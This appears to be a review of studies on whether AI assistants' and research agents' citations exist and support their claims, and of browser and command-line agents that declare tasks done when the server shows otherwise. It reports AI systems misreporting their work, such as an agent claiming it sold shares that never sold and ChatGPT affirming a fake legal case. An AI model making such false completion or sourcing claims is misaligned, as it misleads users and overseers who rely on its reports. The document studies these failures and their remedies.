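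### Invented and dead links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) studied the first two questions in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They took answers from ten commercial systems to the 100 research tasks of *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and requested every linked page. Their abstract mentions 53,090 links, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. When a page returned an error or did not connect, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy, since a copy would show that the link had once worked.

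Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead, and 3% to 13% of all links counted as invented. Google's deep research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rates of both. OpenAI's deep research agent had 10.1% dead links but only 3.5% invented ones, so about two thirds of its dead links had once led to a real page.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with a search tool, at rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. But the difference comes from one product, Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the deep research agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented links less often than the ordinary models did on average.

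They also describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive is incomplete. A real page that the archive never copied counts as invented once it goes offline. They acknowledge in a footnote that this error raises the rate.

The ten systems are from 2025 or earlier. In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered expert questions from 32 fields. Of their 168,021 links, 8.2% were dead. The share of Claude's links that were dead ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare.

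Dead links were easy to repair when Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20% of the links because of timeouts, paywalls and sites that block automated access. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

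This remedy deals with only the first two questions. An agent that has to replace a dead link can choose any page that opens, and the new citation will pass a link check even if the page does not support the claim.

### Links that open but do not support the claim

DeepResearch Bench provided the best-known early figures on whether cited pages support the statements they are cited for. Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract each statement and its cited link, merge duplicates, and judge whether the page's text supported the statement. In 2025, the share of statements judged to be supported, called "citation accuracy", was 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent, 81% for Google's, 84% for Grok's and 90% for Perplexity's. Ordinary models with a search tool ranged more widely, from 39% for one of Perplexity's models to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

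Later figures are lower. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as research agents on questions from DeepResearch Bench and another benchmark. A program extracted the citations and fetched the pages, and a judge model decided whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on the topic | Text supports the claim |
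|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

In the table, the rates of working links and relevant pages barely predict how often citations support their claims. GPT-5.4's links opened 100.0% of the time and nearly all led to a relevant page, yet more than half of its citations did not support their claims. A reader who clicked on a sample of them and checked only that the pages opened and were on topic would have found almost nothing wrong.

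These figures are less precise than they look. The study lists 130 questions, but the share each model completed is always a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests each model answered only 30. The program also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covers every earlier sentence that has no citation. If the agent meant the citation only for the last sentence, the program could count the earlier sentences as failures even though the agent claimed no source for them.

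Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make. When the limit rose from 2 calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average fall was 42 percentage points (reported as "42%"). The links still opened, and the cited pages were still on topic.

The paper attributes the fall to information overload, in which the model confuses facts from many sources. This explanation is plausible and doesn't conflict with Chaganti's result, because Chaganti showed the model more of each source rather than more sources. But an agent that searches more may also write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and the paper doesn't report how many citations each percentage is based on.

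Du and colleagues tested finished commercial products, while Onweller and colleagues ran models in their own research agent and used different rules for matching claims to citations. Another audit, DeepTRACE, found citation accuracies of 40 to 80%, according to Rasheed and colleagues. Differences in method could easily account for much of this spread, so the newer figures do not show that agents have become worse since 2025.

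### Tracing a mistake to the planner, researcher or writer

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three systems that led DeepResearch Bench's open-source leaderboard in May 2026. In Nvidia's AI-Q, which ranked first, a planner drafts the outline, searchers collect material from the web, researchers write notes with citations, and a writer (which the paper calls the orchestrator) assembles the report.

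The method starts from a sentence in the final report that its citations do not support. A judge model searches everything the writer received for passages that support the sentence. If it finds none, the writer made the claim up. If the passages it finds have no citations, the writer should not have used them. If they have citations but the writer left out ones the claim needs, the mistake is also the writer's. If the writer did everything correctly, the judge repeats the test on the agent that supplied the passage. The search ends at the first mistake or at an original web page.

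On 20 tasks, AI-Q had a citation recall of 58.7%. Tracing attributed 84.7% of its errors to the writer agent, 14.8% to the researchers, 0.4% to the searchers and none to the planner. But when Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each agent, they found mistakes in 70.8% of the researchers' sentences and 30.9% of the writer's.

One reason for the difference is that many of the notes never reach the report. Another is that the method checks the writer first and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a fact and the writer also drops its citation, the error is attributed to the writer alone. The 84.7% therefore shows where the last mistake occurred, and the notes behind it may also have been wrong.

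About 31% of AI-Q's errors were invented claims. The rest were citation mistakes, in which the agent had supporting text but the report lacked the right citation for it. Such claims may well be true, but the reader cannot check them. In the second system, MS-Agent, nearly all of the writer's errors were citation mistakes, and citation recall was 28.5%. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to its own internal notes instead of a source.

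The third system, TrajectoryKit, runs on a much smaller model and had a citation recall of 7.1%. Fabrications made up 95% of its errors, typically a precise statistic cited to a page that did not contain it. Its reports still received quality scores comparable to MS-Agent's. DeepResearch Bench removes the citations before a judge model rates a report's quality, so the rating cannot reflect whether the citations support the report's claims.

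Summaries of a single document were the most reliable material in all three systems. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts that searchers copied from single pages had mistakes, compared with 62% of the sentences in which they summarised several pages. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the writer these extracts instead of the researchers' notes. In a separate test, they told the writer not to use information without a citation. On 50 tasks, each change raised citation recall from about 65% to 70% without lowering the quality score. The standard errors are three to four points, so these five-point gains could be due to chance.

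AI-Q's citation precision in the same test was already 88% before the changes, within the range that Du and colleagues found for commercial agents in 2025. Its recall was low largely because some claims had missing or incomplete citations. A measure that covers only cited statements, as the 2025 accuracies did, cannot detect claims without citations.

### Citations attached after the answer

A citation can support its claim and still misrepresent where the claim came from. A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from memory, then find a page that agrees and cite it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation correct but not faithful. They define a citation as faithful if its source is among the documents the model retrieved, supports the statement, and influenced it.

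A model may settle on an answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. This hardly matters for a simple fact, because the reader can open the page and confirm the answer. It matters more when sources disagree. A reader who sees three citations in a medical answer will assume that the model weighed the evidence, but the citations may all be correct while contrary studies go unmentioned.

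In an extreme case from ALCE, ChatGPT answered questions without seeing any documents, and a program then attached the most similar passage from a search to each sentence. The answers contained nearly as many of the right facts as when ChatGPT read the passages first (38% against 40%), but citation recall fell from 74% to 27%. An answer from memory can be right without resembling any passage in the search results, so the program often had nothing suitable to attach.

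Unfaithful citations are harder to recognise when the model writes and cites in one process. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents with citations:

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that carried a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document, without any context that would make it evidence.
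3. The model answered the same question again, with the altered document among its sources.
4. When the phrase appeared in the new answer, they checked whether the model now cited the altered document for it.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, in 57% when the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The bare phrase was often enough to get a document cited, which suggests that the model matched words when it chose its sources.

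The paper's abstract concludes that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is the share of planted phrases that received a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The result also comes from a single, now old model, and does not show whether the answer itself came from memory or from the genuine source. Wallat and colleagues call their test preliminary.

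### How far to trust an automatic support checker

All these audits use a model to decide whether a text supports a claim, because people cannot read tens of thousands of pages. ALCE's checker matched human verdicts on 85% of statements and 78% of citations. The checker that Hirsch and colleagues used had the harder task of choosing among six labels, and it matched the human label for 76% of 50 sentences. Its kappa was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between two human readers. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reading 50 to 100 of its verdicts but do not report an agreement rate.

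Such a checker is better at estimating the share of a report's claims that are supported than at judging single claims. Suppose it is right 85% of the time, whether or not a claim is supported, and that sources support 70% of the claims. It will then accept 64% of them, which is close to the true share. About 7% of the claims it accepts will be unsupported, but 29% of those it rejects will be supported, so an editor who deleted every rejected claim would lose many good ones.

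The checker's totals also become less reliable when its scores are used to select answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On factual questions, recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9% according to the checker, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% according to human readers. About half of the apparent gain was therefore an artefact of selecting answers by the checker's score. On the "why" and "how" questions, most of the gain was real.

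Chaganti used a checker to repair model-written reports by removing weak claims, rewriting them or moving their citations. Each method raised the share of supported claims, but the reports then cited fewer of the relevant papers. A measure that combined support with coverage of those papers did not improve.

Partial support is a problem because most checkers can output only yes or no. Suppose a claim says that a trial lasted six months and reduced sick leave. One source states both facts, and a second states only the length. Under ALCE's rule, the second citation is irrelevant because it cannot support the whole claim and the first source can do so alone. The human readers could also choose "partially supports", and under their rule such a citation counted as good. Precision scores depend heavily on such choices. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024),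 a revised way of counting raised GPT-3.5's precision from 40% to 72%, but its recall only from 24% to 26%.

Paywalls affect the audits in different ways. Onweller and colleagues count a blocked page as a link that doesn't work, while Rao and colleagues don't count a page as dead if the site refuses access. Sites refused access to 7 to 17% of the links in Rao and colleagues' expert questions, mostly at academic publishers, but 99.7% of the blocked links they tried in a real browser worked. A checker that sees only a paper's abstract may also reject a claim that the full text supports. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the checker the text that the agent retrieved. This tests whether the agent used its material properly, but a reader without a subscription still can't confirm the claim. Journalists and doctors who open the sources themselves also meet paywalls.

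A claim drawn from several sources can fail a citation check even when every citation is necessary. ALCE joins the cited passages before judging whether they support the claim, whereas Du and colleagues and Onweller and colleagues judge the claim against each link separately. In the invented report, claim 7 compares the sales of two companies, and neither company's figures support the comparison alone. When each link is judged separately, both of the claim's good citations fail, and the report's score falls from 8 out of 12 (67%) to 6 out of 12 (50%). This method penalises claims that combine sources, although combining sources is a large part of what people want from a research report.

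## What journalists, doctors and courts found when they opened the sources

Judge models did most of the reading in the audits of research agents. Journalists, doctors and courts have themselves opened many of the sources that everyday AI assistants cited. They found invented references, which a simple search exposes, and real sources that don't support the claim, a mismatch that someone has to read the source to notice.

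### News answers in 14 languages

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search the web. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from real searches by the broadcasters' audiences. The answers date from May and June 2025. In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 of the answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

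The journalists found at least one significant fault in 45% of the answers, and a fault of any size in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with a significant fault in 31% of answers. The table shows only significant faults. The figures for facts and quotations are calculated from the counts in the study's appendix.

| Assistant | Any fault | Sourcing | Facts | Quotations, in answers that had any |
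|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% |

Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant sourcing fault falls from 31% to 18%, and the share with any significant fault falls to about a third. But Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors, so a reader who judged the assistants' accuracy by their citations would have ranked them wrongly.

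Many of Gemini's sourcing faults were visible without opening a source. In 42% of its answers, it gave no link to a specific page, and the study counted each of these as a significant sourcing fault. Another 30% of its answers had a link but still had a significant sourcing fault, which is about half of the answers with links. The journalists also noted that 54% of Gemini's answers credited a broadcaster in the text but linked to something else or to nothing. They noted this in no more than 4% of any other assistant's answers. In one case, Gemini told the American broadcaster NPR that an answer drew on NPR sources, but none of the 11 pages it listed came from NPR.

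The test may have encouraged the habit, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini claimed to follow this request without doing so. The 72% may therefore be too high for people who ask questions without that request.

The journalists also worked for organisations that want AI companies to change how they use news. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison between products fairer, but a journalist could still be strict with all four. The broadcasters' project teams rechecked every fault rated as significant, which guards against unfair ratings but doesn't catch faults the first reader missed.

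There are signs of improvement. The BBC had run a smaller test on answers from December 2024, and between the two rounds the share of its answers with a significant fault fell from 51% to 37%. The true improvement may be larger, because the first round used paid or business versions of three of the assistants, or smaller, because the second round probably had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. Both rounds used models that are now well out of date, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results when the EBU took its case to a United Nations event in July 2026.

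### What the links led to

ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all produced some links to pages that had never existed, including a few on the broadcasters' own websites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who clicked a dead link on a divisive topic would think it had quietly removed an article.

The other fault, citing pages that did not support the answer, took more work to find. Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme had described the rule of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, as authoritarian and illiberal, but the cited page contained no such description. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity gave nine links but used only three. The other six included articles on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called such references "ceremonial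 citations".

Quotations need even closer reading. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant error in one. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that her members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article it cited, she said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". The article is real and covers the strike, and the misquotation is close in meaning, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the two texts.

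A source can support a claim and still mislead. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists and supports the claim from whether it is recent enough and otherwise suitable for the reader's purpose.

The two faults can also occur independently. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbots' answers about a urological disease, two reviewers opened every citation and sorted it into one of four groups by whether the source was real and whether it contained the information. One group was for citations that named one source but linked to a different one that did contain the information. An existence check would reject such a citation, although the reader can confirm the claim by following the link.

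Few readers will check sources this way. Journalists in the EBU and BBC study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports on a survey in which only 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. The share among chatbot users is probably higher, because the 4% is a share of all respondents and only about one in ten people used chatbots for news each week.

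### Medical statements and their sources

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, applied a similar test to medicine with a system called SourceCheckup. They had described the method a year earlier in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), when it covered fewer models:

1. A program generates medical questions from three kinds of text: Mayo Clinic pages for patients, articles for doctors on the reference site UpToDate, and a Reddit forum where people put questions to doctors.
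2. The model under test answers each question and gives its sources.
3. The program splits the answer into single statements.
4. GPT-4 compares each statement with the sources. A statement counts as supported if at least one source anywhere in the same answer supports it.

This rule allows the right source to count even when it is cited next to the wrong sentence. But it also penalises statements that combine several sources, because it judges each source separately.

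The published study covers seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, 50 to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that their sources did not support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

Those two figures together suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but more than half of the answers were fully supported. Independent errors could explain that only if most answers contained just one or two statements. If the errors were concentrated, a reader who checked one good answer would have learned little about the next.

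Some of the errors could matter to a patient. GPT-4 with web search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The cited source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send it in both directions and use less energy. In another answer, the model cited a source for the claim that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the source concluded the opposite. Both sources were real and on topic, so they would have passed the existence check.

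Doctors tested GPT-4 as a checker by reading hundreds of statements with their sources and judging whether each source supported the statement. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. That is good evidence that the checker is usable, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better judge than a doctor. A consensus is easier to agree with than a single doctor because it reduces the effect of individual mistakes.

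In the 2024 version, four of the five models answered without web search, and all four invented a sizeable share of their links. The fifth, GPT-4 with search, didn't have this problem, but up to 30% of its statements still lacked support. A later study, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested references on the intensive care of neurological patients without search, so its results apply only to models working from memory.

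GPT-4 with search did worst on the questions from Reddit, where its sources fully supported only 30% of answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need reliable information get the least reliable answers. But they also note that many of these questions have no clear answer and draw on several areas of medicine, so the one-source rule may explain part of the difference.

All of these models are old. Onweller and colleagues audited newer ones and found that unsupported claims were still common, but they used general research questions, so their audit can't show whether medical answers have improved.

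### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the computer system that helps to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had commissioned the review from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, well outside her field. The book did not exist, and Rudge found other invented references and alerted the press.

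The department published a corrected version in October. Deloitte had removed the invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and it now disclosed that it had used a set of tools built on GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

Both faults appear in this case. A library search would have shown that the book did not exist, but the judgment was real, so someone had to read it to find that the quotation was missing. The disclosure named the model but did not establish whether the tools had looked up any sources, so the case is weak evidence about retrieval agents in particular.

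Rudge also objected to the corrections. In some places, Deloitte had replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had never been based on any particular source. If he is right, Deloitte chose the new references to support claims it had already made.

### Court filings with invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited several decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. The airline's lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them. In June 2023, the judge fined the passenger's two lawyers and their firm US$5,000. ChatGPT had produced its answers without a retrieval system.

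Such filings have since become common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI tools. It had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025, and the total may now be higher because he keeps adding to it. He separates invented cases, which a search can expose, from false quotations and misrepresented cases, which can only be caught by reading the decision cited.

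Neither the database nor the Deloitte affair gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings or reports were correct. Five hundred bad filings would be 5% of 10,000 AI-assisted filings, but 0.05% of a million. A rising count may reflect a higher error rate, more use of AI or greater suspicion among judges.

Invented references are also overrepresented in reported incidents because they are easier to catch than unsupported claims. An opposing lawyer can establish in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but showing that a real case doesn't support an argument takes reading and often ends in a dispute about interpretation. A collection of incidents will therefore contain many invented references even if unsupported claims are far more common. The studies of news and medical answers avoid this problem because their reviewers examined every answer in a sample, including those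 nobody had complained about.

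## BreakingWeb: the page says saved and the server has changed nothing

A reader can check a citation by opening the source, but checking a browser agent's work means inspecting the backend state (the record on the website's server), not just the page. Researchers who run the website themselves can do this automatically. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, did so for BreakingWeb, a benchmark of 519 tasks on seven websites modelled on services such as Gmail, Amazon and Booking.

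Each agent attempted every task twice with the same instruction and starting data, once on the normal website and once on a version with a disturbance. Disturbances included temporary errors, look-alike products, and success messages for changes the server had not made. An agent can detect each disturbance from the page or the server's replies, and a competent user can work around it in a few extra steps. The difference between the two attempts therefore measures the effect of the disturbance, apart from chance variation between runs.

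Six of the agents read each page as text, and three saw only screenshots. All of them had at most 40 actions and 10 to 20 minutes per attempt.

### Five invoices and no other message

One task is to mark all five unread invoice e-mails as read. After the run, a program compares the mailbox on the server with a copy from before the run and lists everything that the agent created, changed or deleted. It checks this list against the required changes (five particular messages go from unread to read) and the forbidden ones (any change to another message). In simplified form:

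score = share of required changes made − penalties for forbidden changes

A run passes only if it scores 1 without any penalty. An agent that marks four of the five invoices scores 0.8 and fails. An agent that marks all five but also changes another message loses points for the side effect and fails. Doing nothing scores 0, because avoiding damage earns no credit. The agent can find the messages by searching, using labels or opening them one at a time, since the program checks only the result.

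The agent never sees the list of required and forbidden changes, so the check is held out. Neither the page's display nor the agent's claim that it finished affects the score. A judge that looked only at screenshots could accept a false confirmation, as the agent did.

### A return that the server never recorded

When someone returns a purchase online, the browser sends a request, the server records the return and replies, and the page displays a confirmation. In the forged-success disturbance, a program intercepts the request before the server handles it and sends back a false success reply that looks normal. The page then works as designed and displays the confirmation. Some versions also make the page display a green "Saved" banner.

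In one such task, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item:

1. The agent filled in the return form and submitted it.
2. The intercepting program discarded the request and sent the forged reply.
3. The agent took the reply as confirmation and declared the task finished at its fifth step, without looking at the order's status.
4. The scoring program found that the required change was missing and gave the run a score of 0.

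The same agent had scored 1 on the undisturbed version, so it could return an item. To recover, it had to open the order, see that nothing had changed and submit the form again. The intercepting program forges only a set number of replies and then lets requests through.

An agent may need to check more than once whether its change was saved. In a shopping task, the first two requests to add a cable to the cart had no effect, so the agent had to check the cart and try again after each one. Yin and colleagues varied the number of forged replies from zero to three, and the pass rates of all three agents they tested fell with each additional forged reply.

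Forged success was the main disturbance in 504 of the 3,114 disturbed runs by the six text-reading agents. Of these 504 runs, 70% failed (62% to 94% depending on the model), only slightly above the 67% failure rate for all disturbed runs. The effect is clearer when pass rates are compared with those on the undisturbed versions of the tasks. They fell by 51.5 points where silent failures of this kind were the only disturbance, and by 4.8 points where look-alike items were the only one. The two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison between them isn't exact.

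Agents coped better with errors they could see. In a share-trading task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sell its worst-performing holding and buy more of its best. The agent noticed that its first request had returned an error and switched to another order form. According to the paper, every later order received a forged reply that described it as pending, so it is doubtful that any agent could have completed the trade. The agent could still have reported that the orders were only pending. Instead, it claimed to have "successfully sold all 92 shares", although no sale had gone through.

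One person's small experiment, posted on an internet forum, found a similar contrast. Two models each attempted four simple browser tasks 20 times. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent claimed success although the page was in the wrong state. It did not report failure in any run. When the experimenter ended the login session halfway through a task and the login page reappeared, one of the models reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. Nobody else has repeated the experiment, and four tasks are too few to estimate a general failure rate.

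### How much the disturbances cost agents and people

The table shows the pass rates and how often a run had failed when the agent declared it finished.

| Who attempted the tasks | Passed, undisturbed | Passed, disturbed | Failed, of disturbed runs declared finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
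| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, screenshots only | 33.7% | 15.8% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots only | 28.1% | 13.1% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots only | 10.2% | 5.6% | 94% |
| People, first attempt (140 tasks) | 76.4% | 66.4% | Not measured |
| People, repeat attempt (140 tasks) | 80.7% | 75.0% | Not measured |

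The pass rates of the six text-reading agents fell by 22.9 points on average, from about 56% to 33%. People's pass rate fell by 10.0 points on their first attempt and by 5.7 points when they immediately repeated the same task. Yin and colleagues point out that the agents' pass rates fell three to five times as much as people's did on the repeat. The first attempt is the fairer comparison because the agents had no memory of an earlier try, and the agents' average fall was a little over twice as large as people's on that attempt.

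The human figures are also imprecise. Four research collaborators made the main recordings, and nobody did both the clean and disturbed versions of the same task. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the 10-point fall is about ten points either way. When a second person repeated 35 of the recordings, the two attempts had the same pass-or-fail result in only 69% of cases. Still, the best agent's pass rate was within about 4 points of people's first attempts on clean websites and about 22 points behind on disturbed ones, although people did only some of the tasks.

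The agents' results are more stable. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 ran a sample of 140 tasks in three rounds, and their pass rates fell by about 27 points on average, with little variation between rounds. The strict pass rule accounts for part of the fall. If half of the full score were enough to pass, the average fall across all tasks would be 16.6 points.

These figures don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. Yin and colleagues designed each disturbance to interfere with a particular task, and real websites seldom send forged success replies. The average also depends on which disturbances they chose. When the three most common kinds are excluded, the rest lowered the agents' pass rates by 10 to 19 points. The study used English-language copies of consumer services and did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

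### Finished runs with a change missing

Yin and colleagues sorted the failed disturbed runs by how they ended. In 75% of the text-reading agents' classified failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Another 18% had all the required changes but also a forbidden one. In the remaining 7%, the agent got stuck, usually by repeating the same action.

The 75% leaves out 250 failed runs, all by Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, that mostly ended without any declaration. Including them lowers the share to 66%. The 18% understates how often agents caused side effects, because a run with both a missing change and a forbidden one counts only in the missing-change group.

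A keyword rule divides the first group further. If the agent's last reasoning contains a word such as "saved", "added" or "confirmed", the rule counts the run as one where the agent believed a misleading sign of success. The rule is unreliable because "I could not get the order confirmed" would also match. It doesn't affect the 75%, which depends only on the agent's final action and the server's record.

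Four of the six text-reading agents declared 99 to 100% of their disturbed runs finished, so their declarations gave almost no information about whether a run had passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 54% of the disturbed runs it declared finished and 55.5% of all its disturbed runs. Coding agents' completion claims on Multi-step SWE were somewhat more informative.

Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs finished. Yin and colleagues conclude that the two models were no more accurate when they did declare a run finished, because 55% and 58% of those runs had failed. But the models failed 68% and 72% of their runs overall, so a declaration by either was some evidence of success. This may have little to do with candour, since both models were slow and some of their undeclared runs probably hit the time limit.

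Agents that saw only screenshots mostly failed earlier in the task. They passed far fewer of the undisturbed tasks than the same models did when reading text, and 57% of their classified failures on disturbed tasks came from getting stuck. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often clicked the same spot repeatedly because they couldn't operate the page. GPT-5.4 was the exception. In 66% of its failures, it declared the task finished when a change was missing. A final check can't do much for agents that cannot find the right button until they get help with that.

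### Commands that return without acting

Agents make a similar mistake outside the browser. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that manage websites by typing commands, for example to update a database or restart a service. When a command ends, it returns a number called the exit status, and 0 normally means success. Agents tend to assume that a command will return within a reasonable time and will have done what they asked, which Yang and colleagues call the return assumption.

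This assumption can fail when a command prompts for input before acting, for example to confirm a deletion. The software that runs an agent's commands often closes their input, so the command gets no answer and follows a default. Yang and colleagues tested 156 such commands with closed input. Eighteen (11.5%) returned 0 without doing what the agent had asked, including a deletion command that left all the files in place. Another 12 that would normally ask for confirmation went ahead without it. In one agent run, a script deleted a database and returned 0, and the agent reported that the data were "still present".

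The 11.5% applies only to commands chosen because they prompt for input. Of the more than two million commands recorded in three public collections, 1,345 waited for input. This count misses commands run with closed input, which don't wait.

Yang and colleagues then built a tool, also called RECEIPT, that keeps the input open, uses the operating system to detect when a program is waiting, and tells the agent. They tested it with five older open models on 15 tasks in which a question blocked the requested action. Over 225 runs, successes rose from 153 with closed input to 176 with the tool, and false claims of success fell from 34 to 9.

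The abstract also reports that the tool used 24.4% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but this is relative to an open terminal where commands wait for an answer. Compared with closed input, the tool raised token use by about 80%, from 4.4 to 7.9 million, and the median run time from 53 to 62 seconds.

### Reading the record again

Yin and colleagues propose that an agent should reread the relevant record before it declares a task finished. They did not test this, but their results suggest that an instruction alone would not be enough, because the text-reading agents already had instructions to verify that the task was complete before ending the run. When Yang and colleagues tested a similar instruction with one model and closed input, successes rose from 33 to 35 of 45 runs, and false claims of success fell from 6 to 5.

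Making the check compulsory seems to work better. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested this on agents that use computer-aided design software. Agents that made a single attempt without verification failed silently in 22 of 156 cases. Two methods that enforced verification reduced this to 5 and 4. When agents received the same feedback under an older, looser rule for claiming completion, they failed silently 14 times. The difference between 14 and 5 narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it suggests that the stricter rule helped in addition to the feedback.

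*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) reports the most direct test of reading stored state. In a simulated office system, an agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The simulator sometimes carried out an action but returned a timeout, which can lead an agent to repeat the action. One agent was told to retry immediately. For the other, a program read the stored state first and retried only if the change was missing.

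At the highest fault rate, the check raised task success from 64% to 100% and cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20%. These figures come from one small model with 25 runs per condition, and the comparison agent was told not to check. The success measure is also too generous. Mansoor and colleagues define success for this task by the customer's status and activation date, not the number of messages, so the 20% of runs with duplicate actions still counted as successes.

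Their program would not have prevented the failed return on BreakingWeb, because it reads the stored state only after an unclear reply, such as a timeout, and accepts any reply that reports success. To catch a forged success, it would have to read the stored state after every important change, whatever the reply.

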